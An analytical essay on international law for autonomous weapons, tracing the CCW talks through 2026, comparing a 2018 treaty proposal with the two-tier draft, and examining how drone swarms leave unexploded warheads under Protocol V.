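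Some opponents would not accept any standard of performance. At the November 2017 meeting, Marie-Hélène Parizeau of UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science argued that people cannot delegate the moral responsibility for taking a life to a weapon, because doing so violates human dignity. *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the ICRC's law blog on 3 December 2026, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. On Parizeau's view, it would be wrong to use even a machine that made no mistakes. Homayounnejad's treaty does not address this objection and could exempt such a machine once it passed the tests.

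The ICRC also has a practical argument, and a performance standard could in principle answer that one. In its August working paper, the ICRC says it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of violations, including attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also says such weapons might spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Better recognition of surrender would weaken the argument about violations but would not reduce the risk of spread.

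The ICRC's proposed ban would cover any system triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents a person. Because the ban depends on what the weapon is designed to detect, it would not cover a munition that searches for trucks, even though the munition kills whoever is inside. States could adopt this ban and still apply Homayounnejad's approach to weapons that attack objects, so the two proposals conflict less than they may seem to. Someone who objects to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity may wonder why the driver's death is more acceptable when the software targets the vehicle.

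### The talks from 2018 to 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. Human Rights Watch's *Alternative Processes for Negotiating a Killer Robots Treaty* (2022) complained of almost ten years of talk "with no tangible results" and urged states to negotiate elsewhere. The *Just Security* article recommends the same and takes the cluster munitions treaty as its example, because willing governments negotiated that treaty outside the Convention after talks inside it had stalled. The campaigners wanted to copy the way governments made the treaty, whereas Homayounnejad wanted to copy one of its clauses. The drawback of negotiating outside the Convention is that powerful states may not join the resulting treaty, as the United States, Russia and China have never joined the cluster munitions treaty.

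In 2023 the parties gave the expert group a new mandate to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An article in Ethik und Militär, *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*, called the mandate "weak and without ambition" and blamed a small group of highly militarised states for blocking progress.

On 2 December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, added some pressure with a resolution on these weapons, adopted by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. Perrin (2025), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*, notes that the resolution mentions a two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The resolution is not binding, but it started informal consultations in New York in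 2025. The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president had asked states to finish negotiating a treaty by the end of 2026.

The group in Geneva worked from a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate from this text, and Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number above 70 a year later. In an interview carried by Al-Monitor (2026) before the March 2026 session, in den Bosch warned, as Homayounnejad had eight years earlier, that if states waited, "We will be overtaken by technological developments."

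On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its report by consensus. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can find, choose and fatally attack a target without a human operator intervening. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but thinks the definition leaves key questions open. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Under the looser wording, a network could count as a single weapon when one sensor finds the target, another confirms it and the nearest drone attacks, even if its components change from one strike to the next. Sari's point matters a great deal for any treaty with technical criteria, because testers need to know what they are testing.

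Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The Convention's review conference in November had to decide whether to begin them. Halfway through the conference, the coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The decision required consensus, however, and Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), the experts will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should have legal force. The ICRC (2026)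 expressed regret on the day the conference ended.

### How close the two-tier approach comes to the 2018 proposal

Like Homayounnejad's treaty, the two-tier approach would outlaw some autonomous weapons and allow others. No source shows that Homayounnejad influenced it, and the idea of banning weapons that cannot comply with the law is obvious enough that many people could have had it independently.

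| | Homayounnejad, 2018 | Expert group's draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A ban on the class, with exemptions | Permission, with prohibitions on some weapons and uses |
| Dividing line | Technical criteria tied to named harms | Ability to comply with existing law; effects that users can anticipate and limit |
| Requirements for the machine | Minimum sensing and computing power, cautious use of force, shut-off, reversion to remote piloting | Timely deactivation or a self-destruct or similar mechanism; no significant change to the mission without a person |
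| Human role | Secondary | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" throughout |
| Revision | Regular comparison with evidence of harm | No schedule |

The draft would also let states keep a minimum number of forbidden weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. It borrows this exception from disarmament law, where the treaties on cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines contain similar ones, but Homayounnejad recommended borrowing a different clause.

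The draft does not list technical criteria that a weapon must meet to avoid a ban. The closest provision was in the July 2026 version, which, according to the ICRC, required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable", with testing in realistic and variable conditions. The word "adequately" leaves undefined everything that Homayounnejad wanted lawyers to specify. A state that thinks its weapon is reliable enough can keep it, as it can today.

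Regular revision would be just as hard to get from the Geneva talks, where a single government could block an update to the criteria. The group took almost three years to agree on a non-binding text. By contrast, two thirds of the parties present and voting can amend the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

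## Drone swarms and the unexploded drones they leave behind

Two months after proposing to borrow a clause from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, Homayounnejad found another use for it in the March 2018 post on the swarm paper. The post is about armed drones that never reach their targets. Homayounnejad feared that drone swarms would leave behind a great many explosive remnants of war, which are unexploded or abandoned munitions that can kill civilians long after the fighting ends.

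### The attack on two Russian bases

On 5 January 2018, 13 makeshift drones carrying explosives attacked a Russian air base and a nearby naval base in Syria. Russia's defence ministry said its forces shot down seven and intercepted the other six electronically. Homayounnejad calls this the first known swarm attack on a real battlefield, but then says it was not a true one because each drone appeared to operate independently, even though they flew close together and navigated by GPS.

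He takes this distinction from Scharre's 2014 report *The Coming Swarm*. A swarm needs coordination as well as numbers. If defenders destroy some of its drones, the others regroup and continue the mission. They might also scatter to avoid detection and reassemble just before they strike.

Scharre thought armies would want swarms partly because of Lanchester's square law, a model of two forces firing aimed shots at each other. A force's strength in this model is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units, so doubling the number quadruples the strength. If 100 drones fight 50 equally good ones to the finish, about 87 of the 100 survive, because √(100² − 50²) ≈ 87. The model fits drones that fight other drones better than drones that dive onto an airfield, because drones diving onto an airfield don't shoot at anyone on the way. David Hambling argues in *Swarm Troopers*,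 which Homayounnejad also cites, that a state could buy 50,000 small drones for the price of one $100 million fighter jet, and that a single hit cannot destroy them all.

### How a swarm leaves live explosives behind

An attacker who sends a swarm expects to lose most of it. The defenders have limited missiles and time, so the attacker sends more drones than they can stop, and a few get through. The others fall short of the target, some with their warheads intact. Homayounnejad, citing the researcher Lachow, adds that this could escalate, with attackers sending larger swarms to overcome stronger defences and defenders strengthening their defences further in response.

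The numbers in this table are invented. They are based on the assumptions that the attacker always wants 20 drones to get through, that 30 percent of the drones brought down land with a live warhead, and that 5 percent of the drones that reach the target fail to explode.

| | Weak defence | Medium defence | Strong defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones the defenders can stop | 80 | 180 | 380 |
| Drones launched | 100 | 200 | 400 |
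| Drones that get through | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Live warheads from drones brought down | 24 | 54 | 114 |
| Live warheads at the target | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total left unexploded | 25 | 55 | 115 |

The attacker does the same damage in every column but leaves more than four times as many live warheads when the defence is strong as when it is weak. Perfectly reliable fuses would remove only one live warhead from each column. How the defenders stop the drones matters far more, because a missile may set off the warhead in the air, while jamming may bring the drone down intact.

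Homayounnejad also worries about children, because small drones can look like toy aeroplanes. The danger depends on the design. The Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that Russia uses in large numbers, is 3.5 metres long, according to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, and nobody would mistake it for a toy. But a child could easily pick up one of the Ukrainian quadcopters described in the same article, which are the size of a medium pizza box and each have a payload of just over three kilograms.

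### What three treaties require

The main treaty on unexploded weapons is Protocol V of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War*, which states adopted in 2003. It covers ordnance that an armed force prepared for use and used, and that "should have exploded but failed to do so". Reading this to exclude a drone shot down on the way to its target seems too narrow, since the drone is just as dangerous to whoever finds it, though a lawyer could object that it never reached the point where it should have exploded.

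Article 3 requires whoever controls the territory to mark and clear the remnants "as soon as feasible" after active hostilities end. If the force that used the munitions does not control the territory, it must help "where feasible" with money, equipment, expertise or people. Maresca, a legal adviser at the ICRC, describes Article 3 in *A new protocol on explosive remnants of war* as the first clear treaty rule that armies must clear munitions other than landmines after the fighting. Maresca recounts that earlier drafts only asked users "to cooperate" in clearing land they did not control, until the United States proposed stronger wording.

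Article 4 requires the parties to record the munitions they use "to the maximum extent possible and as far as practicable". They must share this information after active hostilities end, subject to their legitimate security interests. A voluntary annex lists what to record, including the areas targeted, the number and type of munitions, and where unexploded ones probably lie.

Article 9 only encourages states to prevent remnants. The annex suggests quality control in factories, live-fire tests and proper storage, all of which help munitions explode when they should. In the invented example, these measures would affect the one dud at the target but do almost nothing about the drones the defenders brought down.

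The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996) covers mines, booby-traps and certain other devices, which Protocol V excludes. An ordinary attack drone is not a mine, but one that lands beside a farm road and waits to explode under a passing truck arguably is, because the treaty defines a mine as a munition on or near the ground that a person or vehicle sets off. The stricter rules on mines would then apply, including the duty to clear them.

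Amended Protocol II also bans booby-traps and other devices in the form of "apparently harmless portable objects" designed to contain explosives. This ban probably doesn't cover a drone that misses its target and happens to resemble a toy. Such a drone is neither a booby-trap, which is meant to catch someone who disturbs it, nor one of the "other devices", which people put in place by hand.

Homayounnejad wants to borrow this treaty's requirement that deminers be able to detect anti-personnel mines. He would also take self-destruction and self-deactivation, two of the five criteria for exempt weapons, from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. A munition can deactivate itself when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. He would add "integrated diagnostics". He does not explain in the post how these would work, but a drone that could report whether its warhead was still live would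 be much safer to approach.

### Whether better technology makes the duties stricter

Homayounnejad fears that phrases such as "where feasible" let states acting in bad faith avoid their obligations under Protocol V. He argues that states should be less able to rely on these phrases when the munitions are drones. Unlike an artillery shell, which cannot transmit its landing position, a drone may carry satellite positioning, cameras and a radio link, so its owner may already have the data that Article 4 calls for.

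The text gives this argument some support. Article 5 defines feasible precautions as those practicable in "all circumstances ruling at the time", and a force's equipment is surely one of those circumstances. Maresca writes that the negotiators wanted flexibility for the difficulties of post-war work and did not mean the phrases as "loopholes for inaction".

Better records would also help the people who clear munitions, who, according to Maresca, mostly learn where the dangerous areas are from accidents and from local communities. Armies are slow to share what they know because most have no system for gathering, approving and sending it. Drones could gather much of this information, but an officer would still have to approve its release. Flight records may be harder to release than a list of shelled fields because they can reveal launch sites and routes.

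The bigger difficulty is that the drones most likely to become remnants are also the most likely to have lost their radio link or their electronics. If a drone flying at 30 metres a second sends its last position ten seconds before it falls, it lands within about 300 metres of that position, an area of 28 hectares. If jamming cuts the link ten minutes before the drone falls, the radius grows to 18 kilometres and the area to about 1,000 square kilometres, although the planned route would narrow the search. In a true swarm, a neighbouring drone might record where the first one fell, unless the jamming had also cut the links between them.

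Damage to a drone is a bigger problem for self-destruction than for recording the drone's position. A position sent before the crash remains useful, but a self-destruct mechanism has to work after someone has shot the drone. Self-deactivation is more promising, because a battery runs down whether or not the rest of the drone still works. But the explosive remains, and a deminer cannot tell from a distance that the battery is flat.

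Cheap drones may be built without safety features. Verbruggen (2021), in *Drone swarms*, warns that small, disposable drones have little room for power, processing, sensors or communications. If safety features added $200 to Hambling's price of $2,000 per drone, the same $100 million would buy about 4,500 fewer drones, and a general might well prefer the extra drones. When Switzerland proposed compulsory self-destruct and self-deactivation features for submunitions during the Protocol V talks, China, Russia and Pakistan were among the states that objected to the cost.

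A flexible standard therefore rewards states for choosing crude drones, which give them the best excuse for recording nothing. Homayounnejad partly anticipates this problem. He accepts that some features will add to production costs and may have to be required by law, which is why he turns to the other two treaties. His reading of "where feasible" is sound for drones that have recording equipment, but it doesn't require anyone to install that equipment.

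More electronics may not make clearance safer, either. Hewitson and Timtchenko (2026), in *Ukraine Rethinks Mine Clearance for a New Age*, describe programmable fuses that react to proximity, magnetism or movement, or that go off after a delay. Deminers used to check whether a suspicious device was safe by moving it remotely, but these fuses make that test unreliable. The fuses are designed to kill and are not safety features, but someone standing over a damaged drone may not know which kind it has, and a stalled self-destruct timer is also dangerous.

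### Swarms and salvos since 2018

According to Verbruggen, no army had used a true swarm in battle by early 2021. The media's "swarms" were drones that people had programmed in advance or were steering remotely. Kallenborn, in *Swarming Drones*, dates the first use of a swarm by a state to May 2021, when Israel used one in combat.

Neither side in the war in Ukraine has combined large numbers of drones with coordination between them. *Drone Swarms* (2026), by the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, describes Russian attacks in which hundreds of drones follow assigned routes, mixed with decoys that use up the defenders' ammunition. There is no public evidence that these drones divide targets among themselves or reorganise after losses. Some Ukrainian drones do coordinate in this way, using software such as Swarmer's Styx, but in groups of three, eight or at most about twenty-five.

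Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, according to Fink and Westlake (2026, *NATO Drones*), who develop such systems themselves. It is unclear from this figure how many of those missions involved drones acting as a group. In the model they describe, the software works out which drone is best placed to continue, while a person confirms the target and decides whether to attack. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a similar division of labour for cargo. An operator marks an area on a map, the system plans collision-free routes, and the drones fly there without GPS. The operator takes over for the last few minutes.

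Drones can also be autonomous without coordinating. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 quadcopters at Russian air bases from trucks parked nearby. Scientific American reports that operators flew them remotely, but that software trained on images of bombers could take over and complete the strike if a signal failed. Militarnyi does not count this as a swarm because the drones did not act as a group. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years.

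Homayounnejad was right about saturation attacks, but they have not involved coordinated swarms. The difference hardly matters for explosive remnants, since a warhead that falls in a field is just as dangerous if the drone never communicated with others. But it matters a great deal for his argument that smart features make the legal duties stricter. The largest salvos consist of Shaheds, which cost $20,000 to $50,000 each and generally cannot send information back, although some Russian ones reportedly carry communication equipment. His argument is therefore weakest for the attacks in which the most drones fall.

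Jamming has also pushed designers away from radio. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that drones trailing a fibre-optic cable now make up 70 percent of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20 percent. Such a drone cannot radio its position from the ground once the cable breaks. But its operator may still have video of the flight up to that moment, so a unit that saved the video and matched it to a map could meet much of Article 4.

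### Unexploded drones in Ukraine

Reports from the Russian side confirm that drones come down with live warheads. In August 2026, RT's *МО России показало работу сапёров по обезвреживанию БПЛА ВСУ* (2026) relayed defence ministry footage of sappers in the Zaporizhzhia region dealing with a Ukrainian fixed-wing drone that had been brought down by jamming, with its warhead unexploded. A month earlier, a Russian sapper described defusing a home-made drone warhead of about 100 kilograms, some 70 of them explosive, according to Кошеленко (2026), in *Сапер Лудик разминировал 100-килограммовый боеприпас с дрона ВСУ*. Both accounts come from Russian state media, and neither indicates how often this happens. The home-made warhead is also a problem for Article 9, because its advice on certified quality control is of little use to a workshop near the front.

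The wider figures do not separate drones from mines and shells. Ukraine counts 1,688 civilians harmed by mines and unexploded munitions since the full-scale invasion, and farmers are the worst-hit occupation (Katola, 2026, *Mines and unexploded munitions have harmed 1,688 civilians since Russia’s full-scale invasion*). Drones may account for many of these casualties or very few, so we cannot use the figures to test Homayounnejad's forecast. Recording the type of munition in each accident would show how many drones cause, and would take fairly little effort.

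Clearance figures from Ukraine suggest that Homayounnejad was right to care about records. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine demines over 1,300 hectares in September* that the country's military cleared about 13 square kilometres (1,347 hectares) that month, while the government's new plan covers 132,000 square kilometres. At that rate the work would take some 800 years. But teams do not have to clear every suspect field, because a survey can show that some are safe. The Swiss demining organisation FSD (2026) has surveyed 134 square kilometres of Ukraine since June 2022 and cleared just under six. With reliable records of where drones fell, survey teams would know where to look first.

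Fraunhofer IFF's *Autonomous Drone Technology for Safe Explosive Ordnance Disposal* describes a group of drones whose different sensors can together find even non-metallic mines. A drone made of foam and plywood is hard to find with a metal detector alone, so using several kinds of sensor might partly make up for the lack of a rule requiring drones to be detectable.

The law is moving slowly. According to the United Nations' *Report on the 2025 Meeting of Experts*, the parties to Protocol V were still discussing recording and preventive measures in September 2025. The Protocol's main duties to clear remnants and share records begin only after active hostilities end, so farmers in a long war have to work around whatever has fallen on their land. A rule requiring armies to share the locations of downed drones during the fighting would protect farmers sooner, but few armies would tell an enemy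 where their drones had been.
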